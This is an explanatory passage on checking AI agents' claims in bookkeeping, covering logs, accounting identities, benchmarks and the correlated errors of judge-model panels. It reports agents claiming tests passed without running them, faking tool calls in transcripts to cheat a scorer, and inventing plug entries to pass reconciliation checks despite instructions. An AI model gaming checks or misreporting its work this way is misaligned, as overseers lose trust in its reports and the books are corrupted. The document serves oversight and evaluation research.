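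Claims about results require a different record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported that all tests had passed, although its log showed that it had searched the test files but never run a test. The missing action was enough to discredit that report. But *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, warns that even a completed log entry does not show that the system reached the intended state. To find out whether a supplier was paid, the pump maker should check the bank statement rather than the agent's log of payment commands.

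The record must also concern the right thing at the right time. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that a fix was running and healthy on a live system. A real health check had given a good result, but for the previous version. A bookkeeping agent could make the same mistake by correcting the warranty provision in the ledger after the monthly report had gone to the bank. The correction would be real and easy to find, but the bank would still have the old figure.

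Reviewers who cannot check every report should start with those that claim the work is complete. In *AgentSWE*, all nine reports that the record did not support claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent has little to gain from inventing a failure.

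Comparing the report with the agent's original plan can also help. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied thousands of sessions with coding agents and found that the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the plan rather than the work. An agent that set out to match every invoice to a purchase order, then switched to spot checks, might still report that it matched them all. The study compared only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show how often this leads to a false statement.

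### What a log cannot show

A log is useful only if the agent cannot change it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts. A company should have separate software write the log and store it where the agent cannot edit it.

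Even an accurate log can omit the information needed to check a claim. Yang and colleagues started with 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. They could not classify 56 because the surviving records did not show the state of the work at the time. The agent's log cannot confirm the 1,100 saved hours either.

A log does not show whether an agent's review was competent. In OverclaimBench, 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. Agents also failed to report about one in six of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly and then certified the proof. It had apparently recognized a familiar argument and filled in the correct step. An agent could similarly approve an invoice for 14 pump housings when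 the order was for 12, and the log would show that it had opened both documents.

The pump maker could test for this by adding copies of a few invoices with deliberate errors, such as a wrong quantity or a duplicate number, and counting how many of the errors the agent reports. It should first check, as Smyth and colleagues did, that a model given only the relevant documents finds each error and reports nothing once the error is removed. The test would measure how often the agent catches the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, and real errors may be harder to spot.

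## What can accounting identities and other consistency checks catch?

The pump maker's accountant can find some errors in the monthly report without opening an invoice or a bank statement, because certain figures in the accounts have to agree. A consistency check tests whether claims can all be true together, but doesn't establish which of them are true. Accounting has many such checks because of how companies keep their books.

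### How the books tie together

In double-entry bookkeeping, a company records every transaction in at least two accounts, with equal debits and credits. When the pump maker sells $5,000 of pumps on credit, it adds $5,000 to what customers owe and $5,000 to revenue. Revenue adds to profit, which belongs to the owners, so both sides of the main accounting identity rise by the same amount:

assets = liabilities + equity.

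Assets are what the company owns or is owed, liabilities are what it owes, and equity is what remains for the owners. Other identities connect one statement to another. The closing cash on the cash flow statement must equal the cash on the balance sheet. Each opening balance must equal the previous period's closing balance, unless the company has restated its earlier accounts. If the owners put no money in and take none out, equity must rise by the period's profit.

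The pump maker's figures for the third quarter, in thousands of dollars, satisfy all of these:

| | June 30 | September 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 600 | 800 |
| Owed by customers | 900 | 1,000 |
| Inventory and equipment | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| **Total assets** | **4,000** | **4,200** |
| Owed to suppliers and lenders | 1,700 | 1,590 |
| Warranty provision | 300 | 310 |
| Equity | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| **Total liabilities and equity** | **4,000** | **4,200** |

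Revenue was 4,200 and expenses were 3,900, so profit was 300, which is also the rise in equity. The cash flow statement starts from profit and adjusts for everything that made cash move differently. Customers owed 100 more, inventory and equipment fell by 100, the company paid down 110 of debt, and the provision rose by 10 without any payment:

300 − 100 + 100 − 110 + 10 = 200.

Cash therefore rose from 600 to 800, as the balance sheet shows.

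If the finance agent types the closing cash as 880, the listed assets add up to 4,280 instead of 4,200, and the balance sheet no longer agrees with the cash flow statement. Each failed check proves that at least one of the figures in it is wrong. The error is probably in cash, the only figure in both checks, but the failures don't prove this. One wrong figure can break several identities, so two failed checks don't necessarily mean two errors.

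If the agent instead records a $200,000 credit sale that never happened, every check still passes. Revenue becomes 4,400, profit 500, the amount owed by customers 1,200 and equity 2,500. Both sides of the balance sheet total 4,400. The cash flow statement starts from a profit that is 200 too high, but it subtracts a rise in customer debts that is also 200 too high, so it still ends at 800.

The warranty provision has the same problem. If it should have been $450,000 instead of $310,000, the provision and the quarter's expenses are both $140,000 too low, but all the identities still hold, as they would for any provision with a matching expense. The provision also has its own identity, in which the opening balance plus new charges minus repairs paid equals the closing balance. With an opening balance of $300,000, charges of $120,000 and repairs of $110,000, the closing balance is $310,000,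 as reported. But the new charge is itself the estimate in dispute, and a wrong estimate would also satisfy the identity because the closing balance would change with it.

Most accounting software rejects an entry whose debits and credits differ. A balance sheet from such software will balance whatever the agent did, so a balanced sheet is not evidence of good work. Consistency checks are more useful when a language model writes the statements itself or copies figures from one document to another.

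### How well programs and models apply the checks

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether software can find broken identities in the accounts of 43 large American companies. Panda took the main figures from each company's annual report and made 1,942 flawed versions by changing one figure at a time, mostly by 0.5% to 20%.

A simple program that checked 15 relationships raised no false alarms on the original statements and caught 52.8% of the errors. It found every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of the arithmetic errors within a statement and 14% of the errors involving the previous year. At the strictest setting, the size of an error hardly mattered, because the program caught any deviation in the relationships it checked and missed even large ones elsewhere.

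The program raised no false alarms partly because Panda chose relationships that held exactly in the original data and had calculated some missing totals by subtraction. When Panda extended the program to 30 relationships, it caught every error but also flagged every correct statement. The added rules failed because the statements were abridged. For example, Cisco's listed cash, money owed by customers and inventory came to $18.2 billion, while its total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in items the abridged version omitted, such as prepaid expenses.

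Language models might be expected to understand this, but most of them made the same mistake. Panda gave them 105 sets of statements, 62 with an error and 43 without, and completed 14 runs, each with a different model:

| Checker | Errors caught | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program with 15 rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
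| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the correct statements as wrong. Their arithmetic was usually correct. Panda read GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that in 39 of them the model had calculated a real difference and then mistaken an omitted item for an error, which a calculator would not have prevented.

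The instructions partly explain the false alarms. One item on the checklist was whether cash, customer debts and inventory add up to total current assets, which is untrue of many companies. Panda also wrote a version with a warning about omitted items, but did not compare the models on it. The false-alarm rates therefore apply only to this checklist and may be much lower with a better one. Still, a company writing its own checklist could easily make the same mistake.

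Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also depended partly on how the errors were created. Changing a figure by a percentage often left stray decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, and the model sometimes cited these as suspicious. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the model's recall fell from 100% to 79%, though it still raised no false alarms. Two later Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, flagged every correct statement under the original checklist, so a company that relies on a model for this job should retest it after every upgrade.

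### Why recall alone misleads

Judged only by recall, most of these models look excellent. To see the problem, take a hypothetical checker with a recall of 87% and a false-positive rate of 95%, and give it 1,000 statements of which 5% are wrong:

correct flags: 0.87 × 50 = 43.5

false flags: 0.95 × 950 = 902.5

share of flags that are correct: 43.5 / (43.5 + 902.5) = 4.6%.

An accountant who picked statements at random would find errors slightly more often, in 5% of them. The checker passes only 54 statements, and 6.5 of those, or 12%, are wrong. This happens whenever a checker flags a larger share of the correct statements than of the wrong ones.

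At GPT-4.1's actual rates, 5.2% of its flags would be correct, which is barely better than chance. In the benchmark, a model that flagged everything was right 59% of the time because 62 of the 105 statements contained an error. The same model would be right far less often at a company whose statements are mostly correct.

When errors are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make many flags false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the 43 correct statements, but the sample is so small that its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 8.2%. At that rate, and with its 79% recall on rounded figures, only about a third of the statements it flagged would contain errors.

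False alarms are also a problem when a model checks words against numbers. One example in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a report that puts growth in passenger volume at 10.9% in the text but 5.7% in a table. The researchers planted errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, and asked several models, all old by now, to find them. The strongest, GPT-4o, caught 57% of the errors that required this kind of reasoning, but only 28% of the errors it reported in that category were real and correctly classified.

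### Errors that leave the books in balance

Some of the most important accounting errors break no identity because they concern what a transaction was rather than its amount. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) generated a year of records for each of 30 fictional Brazilian companies and planted two errors in each: one that fixed rules could detect, such as a duplicated entry, and one that required judgment, such as a cost recorded in the wrong period or a personal expense booked as a business one. They then recalculated the later statements so that the books would normally still be consistent.

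A program with fixed rules caught 28 of the 30 detectable errors. It caught none of the 30 that required judgment, because it was designed without rules for them. A rule could flag restaurant bills on weekends, for example, but it would describe how the company ought to behave, so breaking it would be grounds for suspicion rather than proof of an error.

In a later test on 60 fictional companies, Theodoro and Theodoro added an agent, which could in principle supply the missing judgment, to a stronger set of rules. The agent contributed 9 correct findings and 123 false ones. They also calculated the cost of mistakes, counting 250 Brazilian reais for each false finding and the expected fine for each missed error. On average the agent made the audit slightly cheaper, by an amount that could be due to chance, but it raised the cost for 45 of the 54 companies where it made any difference. They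 call these results exploratory because the study failed one of its own validity checks.

### Replaying the entries

An agent that keeps books produces journal entries, which record individual transactions, and a balance sheet that should follow from them. A program can add up the entries and compare the result with the agent's balance sheet. This comparison needs no answer key, so the pump maker could run it every month.

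Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, measured how often these two versions come apart. They gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts for fictional businesses, along with opening balances, and asked for journal entries and a closing balance sheet. A program then replayed each model's entries through a ledger. On the 480 bundles without a planted contradiction, the results were:

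| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Entries written, as a share of those needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

Four of the models often wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet and then reported a different one. For DeepSeek Chat, the gap in accuracy between the two balance sheets was about 41 percentage points. A company using such a model should have ordinary software calculate the balance sheet from the model's entries.

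GPT-5 had almost no gap, yet more than half of its balance sheets were wrong. Grok-4.3 also had a small gap, partly because it wrote only 40% as many entries as it needed. Leaving out a whole entry removes equal debits and credits, so the books still balance. A correct total also doesn't show that the entries cite the right documents. In a smaller test with Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents.

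Tumpati and colleagues then tried using the comparison to correct the models. If a model reported current assets of $48,500 but its own entries implied $51,300, for example, the program showed it the mismatch. The model then had one chance to revise, with no hint of the right answer. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested.

However, the feedback made some models worse at identifying contradictions between documents in a bundle, such as an expired tax exemption certificate alongside an invoice that still charged no tax. The correct response was to report the contradiction and not produce a balance sheet. With the feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of correctly identifying these contradictions fell by 52 points, Qwen's by 17 and Gemini's by 13, though Gemini's drop could be chance. The feedback concerned only differences between a model's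 own figures, so it encouraged the model to make those figures agree when the problem was in the documents.

### Passing a check without fixing the books

An agent that knows which check it has to pass can make up numbers to pass it. This happened in AccountingBench, a 2025 test in which the research company Penrose had models close a year of books for a real software business. *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (Public Accountant, 2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of human accountants' after the first month, but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

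The models had to reconcile the accounts each month, which means explaining any difference between the ledger and an outside record such as a bank statement. They kept passing these checks even as the books deteriorated. Penrose explained, in a Hacker News discussion of the test reproduced on the site frontpage, that models were "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up". One agent wrote in its log, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference".

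People who identified themselves as members of the benchmark team confirmed the behavior in the same discussion. They said they had told the models not to game the reconciliation checks, which made the behavior less common at first, but the models eventually stopped following the instruction. They also said the errors grew because the models either did nothing about discrepancies or made superficial attempts to fix them, so the next month started from balances that were already wrong. In one case, an account's opening balance differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000.

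An invented entry can pass a bank reconciliation because the check tests only whether the difference is zero, and any entry of the right size can make it zero. For example, the pump maker's agent records a $12,000 customer payment twice, so the ledger shows $12,000 more cash than the bank statement. Instead of deleting the duplicate, the agent books a $12,000 bank fee that the company never paid. Cash now matches the bank statement, and the balance sheet still balances. But expenses are $12,000 too high, and a customer who still owes $12,000 appears to have paid. Accountants call such an entry a plug, and people use them too.

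Two totals can also match without any invented entry, as in the law-firm task from Benchek and colleagues, where both balances left out the same fees.

AccountingBench's scores are mostly outdated as a measure of ability, because it tested models from mid-2025 and newer ones are much better at accounting. It is less clear whether newer agents still force reconciliations. APEX-Accounting can't settle this, because its judge model receives an agent's final answer without the steps that led to it.

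The pump maker can make the trick harder by matching individual entries instead of totals. Neither the invented bank fee nor the duplicate payment has a counterpart on the bank statement, so both would stand out. The company could also let the agent report a difference it can't explain, so that it can finish without inventing an entry. An agent could still hide a made-up amount in an account with no outside record, such as the warranty provision, which is a good reason for a person to look at every entry there.

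### Forecasts and hours saved

Consistency checks also work on claims about the future. If the pump maker's agent forecasts quarterly revenue of $4.0, $4.3, $4.2 and $4.5 million, its forecast for the year should be $17.0 million. If the annual forecast is $18.0 million instead, the accountant can reject the set without waiting for results. This assumes that each forecast is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If the forecasts are the most likely values instead, the quarters need not add up to the year when the possible outcomes are skewed.

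Ranges require more care because their ends do not simply add up. Suppose the agent gives a 90% range of $4.0 to $4.6 million for each of four quarters. Adding the ends gives $16.0 to $18.4 million for the year, but that is the right 90% range only if all four quarters tend to miss in the same direction by the same amount. If the misses are independent and follow a bell curve, they partly cancel out. The uncertainty then grows with the square root of the number of quarters, so the half-width of $0.3 million doubles instead of quadrupling:

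$17.2 million ± $0.3 million × √4 = $16.6 to $17.8 million.

A yearly range between these two could be reasonable. A much narrower one needs an explanation, such as a belief that a strong quarter will usually follow a weak one.

The probabilities of an event and its opposite must also sum to one, but an agent asked about each in a separate session may give numbers that don't. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that next quarter's revenue will exceed $4.3 million and a 45% chance that it will not. Someone who bought a bet that pays $1 on each outcome at those prices would spend $1.15 and get back exactly $1. The probabilities sum to 115%, so at least one must be too high by at least 7.5 points, whatever the revenue turns out to be. The agent would also contradict itself if it gave revenue above $4.6 million a higher probability than revenue above $4.3 million, since any revenue above $4.6 million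 is also above $4.3 million.

Checking that an agent's probabilities add up to one takes little work, but the check is easy to pass. A forecast of 70% and 30% for two outcomes passes, and so does one of 10% and 90%. Choosing between the two forecasts requires evidence about the business or about the agent's calibration on past forecasts.

Even the claim of 1,100 saved staff hours can fail a consistency check. If the staff spent 900 hours on the same tasks a year earlier, and the amount of work has not grown, automation cannot have saved 1,100. A failed check proves an error as long as the rule behind it applies, so the accountant can reject the claim without knowing the true figure. But the check would have found nothing wrong with a claim of 600 hours, or 60, because it tests only whether the figures are consistent.

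## What does agreement between models show?

The pump maker could also have two judge models, made by different companies, check each claim in the monthly report, and trust the claims both accept. A false claim would then get through only if both models missed it. How often that happens depends on how many mistakes each model makes and how many of those mistakes are the same.

Models can agree at a high rate without checking the claims. If two models each accept 98% of claims at random, they will agree on about 96% of them (0.98² + 0.02²). The statistic Cohen's kappa corrects for this by counting only the agreement beyond what chance would produce, so these two models would score about zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models in *Reliability without Validity* and found that raw agreement on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare chatbots' answers, was 33 to 41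 percentage points higher than kappa. Like raw agreement, kappa cannot distinguish agreement on the truth from agreement on a mistake.

### How two checkers miss the same claim

The rate of false agreement, in which two models accept the same false claim, has a simple formula. Suppose model A accepts a share p1 of the false claims and model B accepts a share p2. For each false claim, let E1 be 1 if A accepts it and 0 if A rejects it, and define E2 the same way for B. E1 has average p1 and standard deviation √(p1(1 − p1)). The product E1 × E2 is 1 when both models accept the claim and 0 otherwise, so its average is the false-agreement rate.

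The correlation r between the two models' errors is, by definition, the average of E1 × E2 minus p1p2, divided by the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives

false agreement = p1p2 + r √(p1(1 − p1)) √(p2(1 − p2)).

If the errors are independent, r is zero and only p1p2 remains. With error rates of 10% for A and 5% for B, 0.5% of the false claims are then accepted by both models. At a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, reached when A accepts every false claim that B accepts. The correlation is then 0.69, the highest possible for these error rates. It cannot reach 1 because the two rates differ.

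These two models could therefore let through either 5 or 50 of 1,000 false claims, with no change in the accuracy of either model. Disagreement exposes 45 of B's 50 errors in the first case and none in the second, where the company gains nothing over using B alone. The same formula covers all errors on yes-or-no questions if p1 and p2 are overall error rates.

Disagreement between real pairs of models exposes far fewer errors than in the good case. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models whose weights anyone can download, on claims about simple facts, text passages and film reviews. They took each model's verdict both from its answer and from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With probes, disagreement between two models exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

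### Contradictions that two models share

Calculating r requires known answers, but we can prove that two models share some errors without them. Gorbett and colleagues show each model two complementary claims, exactly one of which is true. For the pump maker, these could be "third-quarter revenue was above $4 million" and "third-quarter revenue was $4 million or less". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if we don't know which one it is. The share of pairs of claims for which this happens is the consistency floor, and the rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

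The rate of shared errors can easily be higher than the consistency floor, because two models can also accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers alone then can't show whether they got both claims wrong or both right. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the consistency floor is 6%, which leaves out the other 4 shared errors.

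On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. The consistency floor showed, without using any labels, that at least 2% to 11% were false. On simple factual statements, such as which of two numbers is larger, less than 3% were false.

Half of the claims in this test were false by design, so the 37% is not a forecast for company reports. If only 2% of the pump maker's claims are false, and a pair of models handled them as the worst typical pair handled the test claims, about 1% of the claims that both accepted would be false. That is still a weak result for two checks, since they would reduce the share of false claims by only about half.

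The floor is also least useful for the best models, because a model that rarely contradicts itself produces a floor near zero, however many false claims it accepts. The method works only if the paired claims cannot both be true. "The provision covers pumps sold in 2025" and "the provision covers pumps sold in 2026" can both be true, so accepting both is not necessarily an error.

Choosing models from different families, such as one from Google and one from Meta, helped surprisingly little. With one type of probe, it lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The benefit was small because about half of all false agreement came from the formula's p1p2 term, which depends only on accuracy, and the drop in correlation reduced false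 agreement by only about one percentage point. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would learn far more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

Some shared errors leave traces in the models' internal activity. Gorbett and colleagues ranked jointly accepted claims by the confidence of the less certain probe. In the tenth with the lowest confidence, 23% of claims were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its internal activity, so this method is mainly available to those running open-weight models.

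### How many votes is a panel worth?

A company might try nine judges if two are not enough. The standard argument for a panel is that the judges' individual mistakes cancel out, but mistakes they share do not. A formula from survey statistics measures how much shared mistakes reduce the benefit of adding judges.

Suppose k judges have the same error rate. If their errors are independent, the variance of the panel's average error is v/k, where v is the variance for one judge. If each pair of judges has an error correlation of r, the variance is larger:

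v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

A panel of n independent judges would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average error correlation on 1,000 items was 0.391, so the panel was worth

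9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The first five judges provided 90% of the value reached with all nine.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, only slightly more often than the best single judge (71.8%). On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, a company can identify the best judge only if it has some known answers.

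Ambiguity in the items does not seem to fully explain the judges' shared errors. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct, which is debatable where people were divided. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation between their errors, to 0.456.

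Newer models are more accurate but share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked several panels to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
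| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six Gemini, GPT, Claude and Grok models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Those six plus the five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three rival companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The false-agreement formula gives nearly the same result. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64% of items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on 4.8%, which is more than seven times as often. Each judge then shares about 60% of its errors with the other.

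The effective number of judges measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how accurate they are. Adding a judge that flips a coin would raise the effective number, because its errors are unrelated to the others', but it would make the panel's decisions worse. In the table, the panel of 11 is worth the most independent votes but is less accurate than the three-model panel, which is worth 1.41. On a second dataset, on response safety, the panel of 11 had the most accurate majority vote, so there is no general rule for whether adding weaker models helps.

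*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) estimated that 32 judges provided only about two effective votes when each verdict was counted as simply right or wrong. The estimate rose to between 2.3 and 6.5 under measures that compared the spread of the judges' verdicts with the spread of human opinion. In small panels, replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, but finding the right replacements required human verdicts.

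Ignoring shared errors can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of reports from two agents, counting the votes as 1,000 independent observations overstates the evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled their data and compared a test that pooled votes in this way with one that treated each pair of responses as a single observation. In up to 28% of the comparisons, only the test on pooled votes found a significant difference.

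### Why models make the same mistakes

Models also make overlapping errors outside judging tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random errors would have matched 33% of the time, because each question had three wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

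A judge model's own mistakes affect the scores it gives. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge marked mistakes they shared with it as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks when they were right and the judge was wrong. A company that checks a new agent with an old judge model could therefore get too many alarms, and one that uses a model closely related to the agent could get too few.

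Using a different kind of model as a checker may not solve the problem of shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialized decision models. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. The cause is unclear. It could be similar training, ambiguous instructions, or disagreement among the humans who supplied the reference scores.

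### When a second review helps

A second model can still be useful for finding errors. A lone dissenting judge doesn't change the result of a majority vote, but a reviewer improves the report by finding even one mistake that everyone else missed. The usefulness of a second review depends on how many new errors it finds and how many false alarms it raises.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Claude then reviewed the work in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it, and models from other companies reviewed it too. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

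That result may reflect GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer rather than the benefit of using a different model. On the 29 pieces for which Song could make the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A weaker model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better on its own than Claude reviewing its own work. So the experiment supports adding a capable second reviewer that is a different model, but it doesn't show how much using a different model helps by itself.

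The mixed pair also tended to miss the same errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed the same 65. If their misses had been independent, together they would have found about 64% of the errors instead of 57%. Putting these counts into the false-agreement formula gives an error correlation of about 0.31.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Song ran each type of review three times, and the headline result comes from one of the best pairings. Across the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. A program decided whether each finding matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Only about 30% of either reviewer's findings matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real flaws that Song had not planted, but a person would still have to review them all.

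Claude did better than the other models on code but worse on tutorials. Song's explanation is that Claude understands its own programming habits, while an outsider brings different expectations to a document. This is only a guess, and it is hard to say whether a set of accounts is more like code or a tutorial.

### What disagreement proves

Without an answer key, disagreement between two judges shows a minimum number of errors, but agreement proves nothing about their accuracy. If two judges differ on 40 of 100 yes-or-no items, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 40, so they have made at least 40 errors between them. At least one judge is therefore wrong on 20 or more items, and is no more than 80% accurate. This holds however strongly their errors are correlated. In general, if two judges disagree on a share d of the items, at least one has an error rate of d/2 or more.

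The 40 disagreements do not show which judge is worse. One judge could be wrong on all 40 items, or each could be wrong on 20. Both could also be wrong on any number of the 60 items where they agree. Shared errors can go unnoticed in larger panels too. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that vote entropy, a common measure of disagreement, is zero for any unanimous panel, whether it is right or wrong.

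A company can use this logic to build an alarm. The company sets a standard that every judge should meet, and the alarm goes off if no possible set of correct answers would let all the judges meet it. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, calls this a no-knowledge alarm because it requires no knowledge of the subject or the correct answers. With a standard of 85% accuracy, for example, the 40 disagreements would set it off.

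Such an alarm can work even if the company has kept only the totals. Suppose it wants each judge to be right on at least 60% of the true claims and at least 60% of the false ones. Judge A marked 90 of 100 claims true and 10 false, while judge B marked 50 true and 50 false. Nobody knows how many claims are really false, but there are only two cases to consider:

- If 17 or more are false, A caught at most 10 of 17, or 59%.
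- If 16 or fewer are false, at least 84 are true, and B accepted at most 50 of 84, or 59.5%.

In either case one of the judges fails the standard, so the alarm goes off. The alarm never goes off by mistake, as long as every claim is either true or false.

When graders have more verdicts to choose from, a program has to work through the possible answer keys. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel took 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, each with three possible verdicts: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are tied. The two graders were GPT-4 and the team that created the benchmark. There are 351 ways to divide 25 correct verdicts among the three categories. Whichever division is correct, at least one grader was right no more than 46% of the time in at least one category.

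Human experts had judged the same comparisons, and by their majority verdicts one grader was right on only about 14% of the ties. The alarm was therefore correct, but it showed only that some accuracy figure was 46% or lower, a loose bound on the actual 14%, and it could not show which grader was at fault.

An alarm can also mean that there is no single correct set of answers. Two judges who disagree about whether $310,000 is a reasonable warranty provision may both have a defensible view. The pump maker would do better to ask them something more definite, such as whether the calculation uses the failure rate of a pump the company still sells.

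### Accuracy from three checkers

With a third checker and some assumptions, it is possible to calculate how accurate each one is without knowing any answers. Suppose checker A is right with probability p and checker B with probability q. Their errors are independent, and each is equally likely to be wrong about a true claim and a false one. On a yes-or-no item, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

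a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The rate at which two checkers agree is not enough to calculate how accurate each one is. Adding a third checker, C, brings the total to three rates of agreement and three unknown accuracies, which gives three equations with three unknowns.

Suppose A and B agree on 78% of items, A and C on 74%, and B and C on 71%. The values of 2a − 1 are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third leaves the square of A's own term:

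(2p − 1)² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64.

So 2p − 1 is 0.8 for A, which makes A 90% accurate. Dividing 0.56 and 0.48 by 0.8 gives 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C, so B is 85% accurate and C is 80% accurate.

The square root could also be −0.8. Checkers that were right only 10%, 15% and 20% of the time would agree exactly as often as these three. Using the method therefore means assuming that the checkers are better than chance, which is usually reasonable.

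Independence is harder to defend. Suppose A and B are still 90% and 85% accurate, but share enough errors to agree on 84% of items instead of 78%. Nothing else has changed. The method now reports accuracies of about 94%, 89% and 77%. This takes an error correlation of only 0.28, half of what Hossain and colleagues found among GPT, Claude and Grok. At their figure of 0.56, the estimates are further off:

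| Checker | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if A and B have a correlation of 0.28 | Estimate if A and B have a correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| B | 85% | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 77% | 75% |

The shared errors make A and B look better and C look worse. A company that dropped C because of its low rating would lose the only checker whose mistakes were independent.

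The formula also assumes that checkers misjudge true and false claims at the same rate, which is doubtful, especially when false claims are rare. Three checkers that approve every claim agree 100% of the time, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 100%. If 2% of the claims are false, the checkers are actually 98% accurate and catch none of the false ones.

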